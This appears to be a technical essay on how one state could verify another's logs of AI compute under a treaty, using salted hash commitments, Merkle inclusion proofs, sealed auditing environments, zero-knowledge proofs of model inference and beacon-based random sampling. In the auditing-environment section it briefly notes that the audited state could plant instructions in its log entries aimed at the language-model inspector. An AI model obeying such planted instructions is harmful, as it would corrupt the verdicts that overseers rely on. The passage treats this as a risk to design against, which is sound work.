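If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the longer 256-bit salt also prevents even an attacker with unlimited computing power from identifying the true record from the leaf hash alone. There are as many possible salts of that length as there are hashes, so about 63% of the wrong records will also match the hash under some salt. With a 128-bit salt, the attacker would almost certainly find only one matching record.

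These figures hold only if the salts are unpredictable. If A's software generated them from a 32-bit starting number, B would have to try only the 4.3 billion possible starting numbers, however long the salts were.

The word "salt" has a weaker meaning in password storage, where websites usually keep the salt next to the hash, so an attacker who steals one gets both. Such a salt only prevents the attacker from preparing one table of hashes for all users. This difference explains a disagreement about the taxi records. Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, blamed the city for not attaching long random strings to the numbers, while a commenter replied that salting would only have slowed the attack. The commenter was right about salts the attacker can see, but long random strings would have protected the drivers if the city had kept them secret.

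Entries that record nothing need salts too. The dummy entries that A might add to hide its busy hours all have the same content, so B could identify an unsalted one with a single guess. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes a design for North Korean nuclear declarations that divides the country into 151,200 grid points and gives each one a leaf. Only 100 to 200 sites are expected, so nearly all the leaves are empty. If the empty leaves had no random numbers, an inspector who obtained a leaf hash could tell immediately whether the place was empty.

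In this scheme, each entry contains two random numbers, one from the host country and one from the inspectors. The inspectors' number proves that the host made the commitment after receiving that number. Because the inspectors already know their own number, only the host's number keeps the entry secret from them.

### One salt for each entry and each field

If A used one secret salt for the whole log, it would protect the entries only until the first opening. B needs the salt to recompute the opened entry's leaf hash, and could then use it to guess every other entry whose leaf hash it held, as if A had never used a salt. A separate salt for each day would limit the damage, but one opening would still expose that day's other entries to guessing.

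A shared salt would be unsafe even if entries were opened inside an auditing environment where B's officials do not see the salt. Cankaya points out that a malicious device there can leak one bit by deliberately causing a fault. B's computer could therefore leak a shared 256-bit salt with 256 faults and compromise the whole log. If every entry has its own salt, the same number of faults exposes only one entry.

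The same reasoning applies within an entry. B may need a job's chip count and duration to add up chip-hours, but not its project. A can open some fields and keep others closed if it hashes each field separately and joins the results in a small tree. Numbering the fields with k, the formula becomes:

```
field(i, k) = HASH(0x00 ‖ salt(i, k) ‖ i ‖ k ‖ value(i, k))
```

Single fields are much easier to guess than whole records. If all the fields of an entry shared one salt, A would reveal that salt by opening the chip count. B could then try all 1,000 project codes in about 40 billionths of a second. Giving each field its own salt prevents this and adds little data. With four fields per entry, A needs 4,000,000 salts a month, or 128 megabytes, and the inclusion proof for one field grows from 20 hashes to 22.

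Philippe and colleagues also open their declarations in stages. The outer message gives a site's location and status, along with the hash of an inner message that lists its warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. They describe random numbers for the outer message but not for the inner one. If a site could hold up to 50 warheads, 50 missiles, 1,000 kilograms of uranium and 100 kilograms of plutonium, all in whole numbers, there would be 263 million possible inventories, which the RTX 5090 could try in about a hundredth of a second. The inner message also states the isotopic make-up of the two metals. Even with 1,000 possible values for each, the search would take less than three hours, so the inner message needs its own random number.

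### Storing salts or deriving them

A can generate a fresh random salt for each entry and store it with the record. For 1,000,000 entries, this takes 32 megabytes a month. Alternatively, A can keep one secret master key and calculate each salt when it needs it:

```
salt(i) = HMAC(master key, month ‖ i)
```

HMAC is a standard way of combining a secret key with a hash function. Anyone with the master key can reproduce every salt, but B cannot use the salts in opened entries to work out the key or the other salts. A has to protect only the 32-byte master key. A also has less freedom to try different salts until it gets a root it likes, which matters if the root helps to decide which entries B will open.

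The drawback is that if a spy copied the master key, B could guess the low-entropy entries from every month that used it. A could not protect those entries by changing the key, because B would still have the old hashes. Stored salts can leak too, but the spy would have to copy a whole file of them, and the file for March would not help B guess entries from April.

Publishing only roots limits the harm in both cases. After 1,000 openings, B could attack about 1,000 neighbouring leaf hashes, plus some pairs higher in the tree, rather than all million leaf hashes. Entries with long, unpredictable text would remain safe even without their salts.

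If A loses the stored salt for an entry, it fails any challenge to that entry, even if it still has the entry itself, because it cannot show that the entry matches its hash. Losing the master key makes A fail every challenge. As with a missing record, accidental loss cannot be an excuse under the agreement.

Backup copies of the master key protect against its loss but give spies more places to find it. A could instead split the key among five custodians so that any three can restore it and any two learn nothing about it. It could also use a new key each month, so that a leak or loss would affect only that month's salts. However, A's salts take up only 32 megabytes a month, so it has little need to derive them from a key. Deriving salts is more attractive when a system produces millions of hashes a second, as some network devices would.

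### Slow hashing as a weaker substitute

Deliberately slow hash functions also hinder guessing, because each guess takes more computation. Password systems use them for this reason, and Bricman applies them to tests of dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons. Experts write questions and publish them with hashed answers, so that developers can check whether an AI model knows an answer without the experts revealing it.

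Bricman cannot use secret salts, because any developer must be able to hash a model's answer and compare hashes. He instead salts each answer with its question, which is public. An attacker must then start afresh with every question but can still guess answers. To slow the guessing, he suggests configuring the hash function argon2id to take about a minute per hash on one processor core and use 100 mebibytes of memory. The memory requirement makes it harder to run many guesses in parallel on specialised chips.

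This would be feasible for A, since hashing 1,000,000 entries a month at a minute each would keep about 23 cores busy. But the attack would still be feasible for B. Trying all 369 million possible job records would take one core 700 years, or 100,000 cores two and a half days. If B knew the starting hour, trying the remaining 512,000 candidates would take 1,000 cores less than nine hours. At an assumed price of five US cents per core-hour, recovering that record would cost about $430.

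Milder settings give even less protection. In tests that Tom's Hardware reported, the RTX 5090 managed 304,800 hashes a second with bcrypt, an older slow function, at a low setting. At that rate, it would get through all 369 million records in 20 minutes. *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds* (maxdha, 2025), a post on a password-cracking forum, recorded about 9,900 hashes a second per card at a higher setting, which would stretch the search to about ten hours.

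Bricman acknowledges that his scheme is meant to make attacks unattractive rather than impossible, and that anyone could find a yes-or-no answer by hashing both options. The protection also weakens over time, since attackers in 2040 could use the computers of that year on a hash that A published this year. For A's log, slow hashing makes sense only as a second barrier in case the salts leak.

### When the verifier's device does the hashing

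In the designs described so far, A hashes its own entries and chooses its own salts. In the network-tap designs, a device that B trusts hashes the data centre's traffic instead. The device has access to all the traffic but sends B only the hashes, so the salts have to stop B's analysts outside the building from guessing the traffic from the hashes. This makes it harder to decide who should choose the salts.

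If the device chose the salts, it could use them to leak secrets. To send out one byte of A's data, it could try different salts until the hash began with that byte, which would take 256 attempts on average. Cankaya's draft has A recompute every outgoing hash, but this would not detect the leak, because the hash would be correct for the chosen salt. The device could also take its salts from a list that B already had.

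If A chose the salts, it could do the same in the other direction. Software inside the data centre could select salts so that the hashes encoded a message to A's staff outside, who receive copies of the hashes. B installs the taps partly to prevent such smuggling.

The published designs avoid the dilemma by not using salts, but they only partly address guessing. Cankaya's draft calls its commitments "fully opaque" and leaves open how much traffic each hash should cover. It also lets A publish a version of its manifest. This would help B narrow its guesses by showing, for example, which hashes belong to a model's answer. *If you can't trust, then verify* simplifies the design to one hash per answer, so B could guess any single-word answer.

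*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem most closely. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is hashed separately and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, B could find any token in at most 200,000 guesses. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate that a chip as fast as a Bitcoin miner could make 5.2 × 10^20 guesses in a month. That is enough to find any sequence of three tokens hashed together, or of six if only 1,000 tokens are plausible at each step.

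The proposed remedy is to put more into each hash, either by sending at least ten tokens in a message or by hashing about 100 network frames together. Ten tokens may be too few for routine text. If a language model could narrow each token to ten options, an RTX 5090 could try all 10^10 possible sequences in less than half a second. A hundred tokens would be safe at the same level of predictability.

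Even a large batch is vulnerable if B knows most of its contents. The batch might contain a standard form with one blank filled in, or B's agents might pose as customers and fill most of it with their own requests. Cankaya and colleagues note that timestamps and other details could make guessing impossible if B does not know them. But B receives the hashes almost immediately, so it can estimate the time, and the team expects that future formats may leave out unpredictable details.

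Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a set of speed tests by an engineering company, considers hashes that depend on a secret key held by B, the verifier. The key would make it harder for A to forge records, but B could still use it to test guesses. A could no longer recompute the hashes to check for leaks unless it also had the key, and then AES-GMAC, one of the fastest functions tested, would not be binding on A. Amodo Design also wants identical traffic to produce identical hashes, which would let B count how often a message was repeated.

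Cankaya and colleagues describe a protocol that could supply salts. Their device uses it to fill certain fields in network messages, which must hold random numbers that neither side controls. A's equipment and B's equipment each commit to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. If the device used the result as a salt, neither side could control it, and B's analysts could not know it because A's number would stay inside the building.

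The salts would take up a manageable amount of storage. Cankaya and colleagues consider a data centre that sends 200 million frames a second. With one 32-byte salt for every 100 frames, A would have to store 5.5 terabytes of salts a day, or about 0.2% of the storage it would already need for the traffic. The two sides could also agree on one random key an hour and derive that hour's salts from it.

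The side that learns the combined number first could stop the protocol whenever it disliked the result, so the agreement would have to count interrupted rounds as faults. B's device would also hold the salts it had used, so A would have to wipe or destroy the device's memory before B could take it home.

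## What happens when an entry is challenged

Suppose that in June State B wants to see an entry that State A logged on 17 March. B sends A a signed challenge that names an entry number (553,120), a deadline (24 hours) and a root (the one A published at 15:00 on 17 March, when the log held 554,167 entries). A signs a receipt, so neither side can later dispute when the 24 hours began.

A looks up the entry and its salt, computes the inclusion proof and sends all three. The proof contains only 15 hashes, because at 15:00 the entry was among the newest and was on one of the tree's shorter branches. B recomputes the root from these, using the entry number to tell whether each hash belongs on the left or the right. If the result equals the published root, the opening is correct.

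B could also have named the month-end root, but a match would then prove only that A had committed the entry by 31 March. The earliest root that covers an entry gives the tightest upper bound on when A committed it.

A's computers need only seconds to find an entry, so 24 hours is generous. If B only reads the entry, A gains little from the extra time, since A cannot change the entry. The delay matters more if B plans to check the job by rerunning it, because A could use the time to search for false settings that reproduce the logged output. The agreement can prevent this by requiring A to write the settings into the entry, where the commitment fixes them.

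B can also challenge a block of neighbouring entries. If the block is a complete branch of 1,024 entries in the finished tree, B can compute the top hash of that branch from the entries themselves and needs only ten more hashes to reach the root. Separate proofs for the same entries would contain 20,480 hashes. Blocks are essential where the record is raw network traffic because, as Cankaya points out, a verifier without labels from the prover has to challenge stretches long enough to contain whole files.

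A correct opening proves that A had committed to this text by 15:00 on 17 March, but not that the text is true or that the work was lawful. Someone has to judge the content, and whoever does could leak or misuse A's secrets.

| Type of opening | What B receives | Who or what judges the content |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The entry, or some of its fields | B's officials |
| Sealed | A verdict | Agreed software on computers inside A's facility |
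| Zero-knowledge | A proof of one statement about the entry | A test that A and B can write as a program |

### Direct opening, whole or by field

In a direct opening, B's officials read the entry. This requires no special equipment and works well for the 997,000 entries that are neither violating nor sensitive. For the 2,000 sensitive entries, A would rather open only some fields.

An internet standard already supports this kind of selective opening for digital credentials, such as proofs of identity. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines the format, called SD-JWT. The authority that issues a credential replaces each field it wants to protect with a hash of a salt, the field's name and its value. It signs the list of hashes and gives the salts and values to the holder. To prove a date of birth without revealing an address, the holder sends the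 signed list with the salt, name and value for the date of birth only.

SD-JWT does not require the canonical form that A's log needs. The issuer encodes the salt, name and value as one string and hashes it, and the holder passes on that string unchanged. Nobody has to write the field out again and risk adding a stray space. A could do the same by archiving each field as the exact string it hashed.

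Fett and colleagues also hide the layout of a credential. The issuer must shuffle or sort the hashes of named fields so that their order reveals nothing. It may also add decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that correspond to no field, so that a verifier cannot count the real fields.

Both features would help A cheat if it copied them into its log. A credential has an issuer and a separate holder, and the holder decides what to show. In the log, A plays both roles, and if it could choose which fields to open, it would keep the incriminating ones closed. B therefore has to choose the fields, which requires knowing which hash stands for which field, so A must not shuffle the hashes. Decoys are worse because the holder never receives anything that would open them, so A could claim that the hash of any field it wanted to hide was a decoy. Any padding inside an entry therefore needs a label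 and a salt, like the dummy entries that hide busy hours, so that A can open it on demand.

For the sonar job in the example log, A could open the chip count and duration, which are enough for compute accounting, and keep the project field closed. This doesn't help determine whether the work was lawful, because only the project field would settle that, and A wants to hide it.

SD-JWT allows nested fields, so A could split the project field into a broad category and a name, and open only the category, "defence". B would then know how A had labelled the job in March, but could not check whether the label was accurate.

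### Opening inside an auditing environment

Cankaya's draft addresses this by having computers read all the challenged data, with almost none of it shown to people. The data go into an auditing environment inside A's own facility. This environment could be as small as three server racks, and its only connections to the outside are a few optical fibres that both sides can inspect.

The racks hold at least three small clusters of computers, one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts, all with different hardware and software. The clusters are separate because nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden flaw. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, but succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In his design, each side needs to trust only its own computers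 and some glass.

For one of A's log entries, the procedure would run as follows:

1. B sends its challenge down a one-way link. B's end has a laser but no receiver, and the far end has a receiver but no laser. A watches the fibre through a splitter, a piece of fused glass that copies light, and would notice any signal travelling backwards.
2. A supplies the entry, salt and inclusion proof, along with the data needed to rerun the job. Splitters deliver identical copies to every cluster.
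3. Each cluster recomputes the hashes and compares them with the commitment.
4. Each cluster reruns the job and compares the result with the output that A logged.
5. Each cluster runs the agreed screening software, which checks, for example, whether the model is on an approved list and whether its output reveals forbidden work.
6. The clusters compare verdicts. Nothing leaves unless they agree.
7. The verdict leaves through A's equipment, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back again and can send it at a random time. This removes any message that B's cluster might have hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter returns a copy to B's cluster, so that B can detect any change A makes on the way.

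If the entry is clean, B gets back only the hashes it challenged. If not, the verdict can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. Cankaya keeps the output small because B's programmable computers will handle A's model weights and customer data, and leaking even a few bits of these could matter.

The rerun in step 4 needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to guarantee that they are trustworthy. Cankaya therefore has a small, trusted computer send those chips only the job's inputs and withhold the logged output, so that a sabotaged chip cannot copy it.

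The rerun must also match the original exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya lists what A has to record for an exact rerun: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work was divided between chips, the software versions and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Of these, only the batch size changes while a model is answering requests, and A can record it as a single integer.

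Step 5 is the least settled because, although software can compare a model's fingerprint with a list, someone has to decide whether eleven altered lines in a training schedule count as forbidden research. Cankaya suggests using language models as inspectors and cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, whose inspector reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer therefore leaks at most two bits, and 1,000 answers leak at most 250 bytes. But A writes the entries and could plant instructions to the inspector in them. B can propose new screening software later, so A at least has to write its entries without knowing which inspector will read them.

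Arms controllers have built simpler versions, such as CIVET, which analyses radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only a go or no-go result. But a radiation spectrum is much easier to classify than a piece of code, and nobody has yet built Cankaya's version. His draft does not settle how to power the racks securely, how to bring in new software, or whether every data centre would need its own environment.

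### Opening by zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for B's computers in A's building. It lets A convince B that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For a log entry, the statement could be:

```
public:  root, entry number, limit
hidden:  entry, salt, inclusion proof
claim:   the hidden entry lies under the root at that number,
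         and its chip count is below the limit
```

A zero-knowledge proof can show anything that a program could check if it had the hidden data. For example, it could show that a project code is on an approved list, or that the chip-hours in a set of entries add up to less than a cap. Proving such a claim about one entry takes a few dozen hash calculations and a comparison, which is far less computation than running a language model.

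Researchers have extended the method to the models themselves. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* presents proofs that a model with secret weights reaches a stated score for performance or fairness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training and can include audits of fairness and safety. Proofs that a particular model produced a particular output have received the most attention, and they could help B confirm that an agent record came from an approved model.

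The resources needed to prove that last statement have fallen quickly. The figures below for the first two systems come from Cankaya, and those for the third come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 81 million parameters | 128 processor cores, a terabyte of memory | About an hour |
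| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 chip | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use for each token | One H100 chip, 24 processor cores | About 110 tokens a second |

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve averages nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on the same model with a full batch. The operator first commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and B would need about 17 seconds to check it.

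Proving still takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model, which is practical if A has to prove only the challenged entries. With FlashProve, one H100 could prove 1,000 entries of 1,024 tokens each in 2.6 hours, and B would receive 19 gigabytes of proofs and spend 4.7 hours checking them. At that rate, A could prove all 1,000,000 entries a month with four H100s. With zkLLM, 1,000 proofs of 2,048 tokens each would take an A100 more than nine days.

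Few agent records would fit in FlashProve, though, because it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), while an agent working on code may take in hundreds of thousands. FlashProve also hides only the weights, from a user who already knows the prompt and the answer. A would need to hide the prompt and the answer too. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, but presents the work as intermediate progress. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that its paper, its machine-checked protocol and its running code all match. A treaty verifier would have to make sure they do, because a bug in the checking program could let a false proof through.

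Some proofs of inference are not zero-knowledge. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that reveals parts of the calculation to the checker, and estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies commitments and challenges within a single computation. The operator builds a Merkle tree over the intermediate steps and opens a few along random paths, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes. Since the checker sees the opened steps, A would want to use this method only inside an auditing environment.

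FlashProve has a deeper problem as evidence about a log, because it proves a whole-number version of the model, while A's chips ran the ordinary version with its rounding errors. Song (2026) warns in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions can diverge over long texts, or where two next words are almost equally likely. When they do, an honest operator cannot produce a proof, which in A's case would look like a failed opening. The failure could also leak information, since it depends on the hidden numbers inside the model.

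Song's alternative commits to the calculation the chips actually performed and checks a random sample of it, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, an operator could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The defaults are designed to catch companies that save money by quietly serving a cheaper model, but a state hiding forbidden work might need to change only a few words of a record.

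Proofs also need a precise rule. Nobody can prove "This is not AI research" until A and B agree on a test for it. They could use a language model as the inspector, and A could prove that the model classed the hidden entry as permitted. B would have to choose the model after A had committed to the entry, because otherwise A could try different wordings until one passed.

A proof of this kind establishes facts only about the data. Song stresses that a proof of inference shows that the operator has a valid record of the calculation, but not which chip performed it. He also says that it does not establish whether results from outside tools are true. If A logged 512 chips for a job that used 5,000, it could still prove in zero knowledge that the entry reads 512.

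### How long A must keep its records

B can challenge an entry only while A still has it. The log is cheap to store, since 1,000,000 entries a month, at an assumed 10 kilobytes each, come to 1.2 terabytes in ten years. But storing a large data centre's raw network traffic would take roughly three petabytes a day, or about an exabyte a year, based on the storage figures in the traffic-hashing study by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues. Ordinary security practice is to keep such traffic only briefly, if at all. The US government used to ask its civilian agencies to keep full copies of network traffic for 72 hours, according to Cankaya, and withdrew that rule in May 2026.

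A could avoid storing traffic by making it reproducible, so that rerunning a job regenerates the same packets bit for bit. Standard networking software divides data into packets differently each time, but Cankaya reports that specially written software can remove this variation.

A long retention period also gives spies more time to steal the records. The agreement therefore needs an expiry date, for example two years after logging. This date must apply to all entries regardless of content, because if A could choose what to delete, it would delete the entries that show violations. A pending challenge should suspend the challenged entry's expiry, or A could delay its answer until the entry was due for deletion.

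B should keep the roots after the entries expire. Ten years of hourly roots take up less than three megabytes. If a defector later produced an old entry with its salt and inclusion proof, B could check it against the root and know that A had committed to it, even if A had deleted its own copy.

### When an opening fails

Every kind of failure has both an innocent and a guilty explanation:

| What happens | Innocent cause | Guilty cause |
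|---|---|---|
| The answer is late | A network outage | A is stalling |
| The entry or salt is missing | A disk failure | A destroyed evidence |
| The entry does not match its hash | A damaged file | A altered the entry |
| The rerun gives a different output | A faulty chip or a wrong batch size | A logged a false job |
| The clusters disagree | A software bug | One side sabotaged a cluster, perhaps to leak a bit |

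Cankaya treats missing or mismatched data as an outright failure, while a failed rerun or a disagreement between clusters leads to an investigation.

The rule for missing data has to be harsh because A knows which entries are violations. If B picked another entry whenever one was missing, A could delete all 1,000 violating entries, open any of the other 999,000 faithfully and never be caught. B could not detect this from the failure rate, because an honest operator that accidentally lost one entry in 1,000 would fail as many random challenges, on average, as one that had deleted its 1,000 violations.

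A can keep honest losses much rarer than that. If each copy of the log independently lost one entry in 1,000, A would lose an entry entirely about once a month with two copies and about once in 80 years with three. A needs to keep as many copies of the salts, since an entry without its salt also fails the challenge. An operator that repeatedly loses entries has either saved money on backups or hidden something, and either way B has lost evidence it was entitled to.

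Minor damage to a file can be repaired. If a disk error flips one bit of a 10-kilobyte entry, A can try reversing each of its 80,000 bits in turn until the hash matches, which takes a laptop about a second. If two bits are flipped, there are 3.2 billion combinations, which a graphics card could test in under a minute. The same search doesn't help a dishonest operator, because only the committed text will match.

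A missing entry can count against A without being declared a breach. The agreement could attach a fixed consequence to each failed challenge, such as further openings from the same day, and permit an accusation of cheating only when failures exceed an agreed allowance. Similarly, it could give A a short grace period before a late answer counts as a failure.

Failed reruns require more investigation, because a mismatch carries no label to show what caused it. Cankaya describes two ways to get this wrong. If A can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, the threat of detection loses its force, but if B treats every bug as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement. He cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning. He wants both sides to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical, and to agree on a series of increasingly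 intrusive steps that must end by attributing the fault to error or malice. He does not specify the steps, but for a failed rerun they might be:

1. The clusters run the job again. A stray cosmic ray that flipped a bit during the first rerun is unlikely to do so twice.
2. They try other batch sizes and the same type of chip that A used. If one combination reproduces the output exactly, A probably logged a wrong setting, and B records an error.
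3. A opens related entries inside the auditing environment, such as other jobs from the same project and the record of the model's weights. One faulty chip would leave most of these intact, while an invented project should produce several contradictions.
4. Engineers from A, B and a third country examine the hardware and A's backups together.
5. The governments receive the engineers' findings and decide what to do.

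The early steps reveal almost none of A's secrets, so B can take them after every mismatch without implying that A is guilty. The later steps reveal much more, which gives B a reason to trigger them by making its own cluster malfunction. Faults that the engineers trace to B's equipment should therefore count against B.

Some cases will remain unclear even after engineers have investigated, so the agreement has to settle in advance which side the doubt counts against. A missing entry should count against A, because only A controlled the storage. If the clusters disagree and nobody can find out why, neither side deserves the blame, and the fairest course may be to replace the suspect machines and run the challenge again.

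## Who picks the entries

Suppose State A's log holds 1,000,000 entries for March, and the agreement entitles State B to have 1,000 of them opened. What B can learn from those entries depends on whether A selects them, B selects them, or they are drawn at random.

### When the prover picks

If A chose which entries to open, it would pick 1,000 of its 997,000 harmless ones. Every hash would match, and B would learn nothing about the 1,000 violating entries.

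Even if A picked entries at random in private and opened them, B could not tell the list from a hand-picked one. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes the same problem for companies that keep their AI tests secret and publish a few questions to show that the rest are good. Nobody else sees the company draw the questions, and the company has a motive to cheat.

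In arms control too, others can dispute the result when a state controls what it shows, as Patton and Podvig note in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. They cite Russia's presentation of its 9M729 missile to foreign military attachés in January 2019. The United States, which had accused Russia of breaking a treaty with that missile, still left the treaty that August.

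### When the verifier picks

B has good reason to look for violating entries, but it may also look for secrets. A random sample of 1,000 entries would contain two of A's 2,000 sensitive entries on average. If B picked the entries, it could try to fill the whole sample with sensitive ones. The hourly roots show roughly when A logged each entry, so B could challenge entries from the nights of a naval exercise and read what the navy's computers were doing.

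An auditing environment makes such fishing much less useful, because B's officials receive only a verdict. B's computers could still leak one bit by deliberately causing a fault, and B's choice of entry would determine what that bit was about.

Challenges reveal B's secrets as well. In Cankaya's design, A supplies the challenged data, so A sees every entry number that B asks for. Suppose one of A's engineers tells B about a secret project that left 50 entries in the log, and B challenges five of them. A random sample of 1,000 entries would include five or more of those 50 about once in 500 million draws. A would conclude that B had an informant and start questioning everyone who knew about the project.

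This matters because much of B's best evidence may come from people. MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 conference papers describes a study of more than 20 ways to verify limits on AI research, including intelligence gathering and international search warrants. The study singles out whistleblower protection as easy to introduce, but that protection would be weak if B's challenges revealed who the whistleblowers were.

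The "Glass Perimeter", a popular version of Cankaya's design, lets the verifier, B, choose every entry however it likes. B could follow A's descriptions of its data or toss a coin, for example. It would issue thousands of challenges a day. The argument is that this freedom does little harm to A, because B examines only a small fraction of the data, and only inside a sealed facility.

That is a reasonable answer to fishing if the facility really is sealed. It does not protect B's informants, because A still sees which entries B picks. Other governments also cannot tell whether B chose fairly. For example, B might skip a suspicious project to avoid a scandal during trade talks. Unless B picked the entries at random, it cannot use the results to estimate how much of A's work breaks the rules.

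### Mixing chance with leads

If entries are drawn at random, B cannot target A's secrets or expose an informant through its choices, and A cannot steer the draw towards clean entries. But B also cannot use what it knows to choose entries. With 1,000 random challenges, B would miss all 50 entries of the secret project about 95% of the time, whereas it could find one with a single challenge if it could act on an accurate tip.

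Following only leads would be worse, because A could then safely break the rules wherever B had no informant. An agreement can combine the two methods, perhaps with a separate quota for each. Suppose B gets 950 random challenges and 50 of its own choice. If the random numbers come from a public source, A can work out which 950 entries were picked at random and therefore which 50 B chose.

To hide its choices, B would have to draw the random entries in private and send A one shuffled list of 1,000. How well this works depends on how many entries B targets. Suppose A starts with a 1% estimate that someone has betrayed the 50-entry project, and assumes that B would certainly act on a tip. One of the 50 entries would appear on a purely random list in about 5% of months. If A sees one, it should raise its estimate to about 17%, and if it sees two, to about 90%. B should therefore follow up a tip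 with only one challenge if it can.

Larger projects provide better cover because a random list is more likely to include their entries. If all 1,000 violating entries belonged to one project, a random list would include at least one of them in 63% of months, so A could infer almost nothing from seeing one on the list.

When B needs several entries from one project, it can use decoys. If B has a tip about one project, it might challenge five entries from each of 20 projects, including that one. A would then have 20 possible leaks to investigate, and B would use 95 challenges on decoys. B could also wait a few months before using the tip, since more people might know about the project by then.

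A cannot tell whether B's private draw was random. B could pick only entries it hoped would contain secrets. A might accept that risk if all openings took place in an auditing environment. If B's officials were going to read the entries, A would have good reason to insist on a public draw.

### Random numbers from a public beacon

For a public draw, A and B need a number that neither could predict or influence. A randomness beacon publishes such numbers on a fixed schedule. Patton and Podvig discuss several candidates and consider public lotteries suitable too.

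| Source | Operator | New numbers | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST beacon | The US standards institute | Every 30 or 60 seconds | A rival of the United States may not trust it |
| Random UChile | The University of Chile | Every 30 or 60 seconds | Users must trust one institution |
| drand | A network of independent organisations | Every 3 seconds on its fast network | Enough members could collude |
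| EuroMillions | A group of European lotteries | Twice a week | It is slow |

The Chilean beacon generates its numbers from sources including earthquake measurements and Santiago public transport data. Patton and Podvig think it would be neutral enough for most disputes, and they recommend drand for cases where no single organisation should be in control.

In drand, each member holds a share of a signing key. Once enough members have signed the current round number, anyone can combine their contributions into a single signature, and the hash of that signature is the random number. Each round has only one valid signature, so the members cannot choose among several. If enough of them colluded, they could calculate future random numbers early, but they could not change them. If A learned those numbers early, it could arrange its log so that the draw missed the violating entries.

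After A has published its root, both sides wait for the agreed beacon value and calculate:

```
seed    = HASH(root ‖ beacon value)
pick(k) = (HASH(seed ‖ k) mod 1,000,000) + 1
```

"Mod 1,000,000" means the remainder after division by 1,000,000, so each pick is an entry number between 1 and 1,000,000. The two sides calculate picks for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, skip any repeats, and stop at 1,000 different entries. Anyone with the root and the beacon value can check the list.

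The agreement has to fix the beacon and the exact round in advance. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), a study of spot checks on AI calculations, warns that a prover who is allowed to choose among past rounds can search for a convenient one.

B can also draw again from the March log in June, using a June beacon value. If B could draw only once, A would know after that draw which entries B would never see.

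### A worked draw with missile silos

Patton and Podvig apply the same idea to a state that has 300 missile silos and promises, without a treaty or an inspector, to keep 200 of them empty. The state publishes the locations of all 300 silos, together with 200 hashes, each computed from the name of one empty silo and a random number. Every six months, a public random number determines which empty silo the state must open for commercial satellites to photograph.

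In the paper's example, the state takes the number the Chilean beacon publishes at 19:30 UTC on 17 June 2025, the evening before the display. The first 32 bits, reduced to a number between 1 and 200, select line 142 of the list, and the next 32 bits select line 138. The state reveals both lines, which name silos E-15 and D-96, and anyone can check them against the hashes. The last bit of the beacon value then determines which of the two silos the state has to open, in this case D-96.

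The state reveals two lines because it might have listed one empty silo several times, which would show if both lines named the same silo. The draw happens only a day ahead so that the state has no time to empty a silo that should have been empty already. Patton and Podvig estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so a day looks like a thin margin and a later draw would be safer. A's log does not have this weakness, because its root has already fixed the entries.

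Patton and Podvig calculate that the state would reveal only 20 empty silos in ten years, but with two lines per draw the total could reach 40. Their example also shortens each hash to eight characters, perhaps to make the table readable. In a real scheme, this would defeat the draw, because after seeing which line the beacon had selected, the state could choose any silo and try different random numbers until the short hash matched. An RTX 5090, the gaming card that could guess unsalted entries, could try all ten billion of the example's ten-digit numbers in less than half a second. Full SHA-256 hashes would make this search infeasible.

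### Why the root alone cannot decide

The scheme would be simpler without the beacon, but A could then manipulate which entries are picked. The seed would be calculated from the root, which looks random and which both sides already have. Because A creates the root, it could try different versions of its log in private until it found one that selected only harmless entries.

Suppose B opens enough entries that a random draw gives A only a 5% chance of escaping detection. Before publishing, A calculates which entries its root would select. If the list includes a violating entry, A changes one entry's salt, recomputes the 21 hashes between that entry and the root, and checks the new list. On average, A needs 1/0.05 = 20 versions to find one that avoids detection, and it has a 95% chance of finding one within 59. A laptop can do this in a fraction of a second. B then receives a valid root, and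 every opening succeeds.

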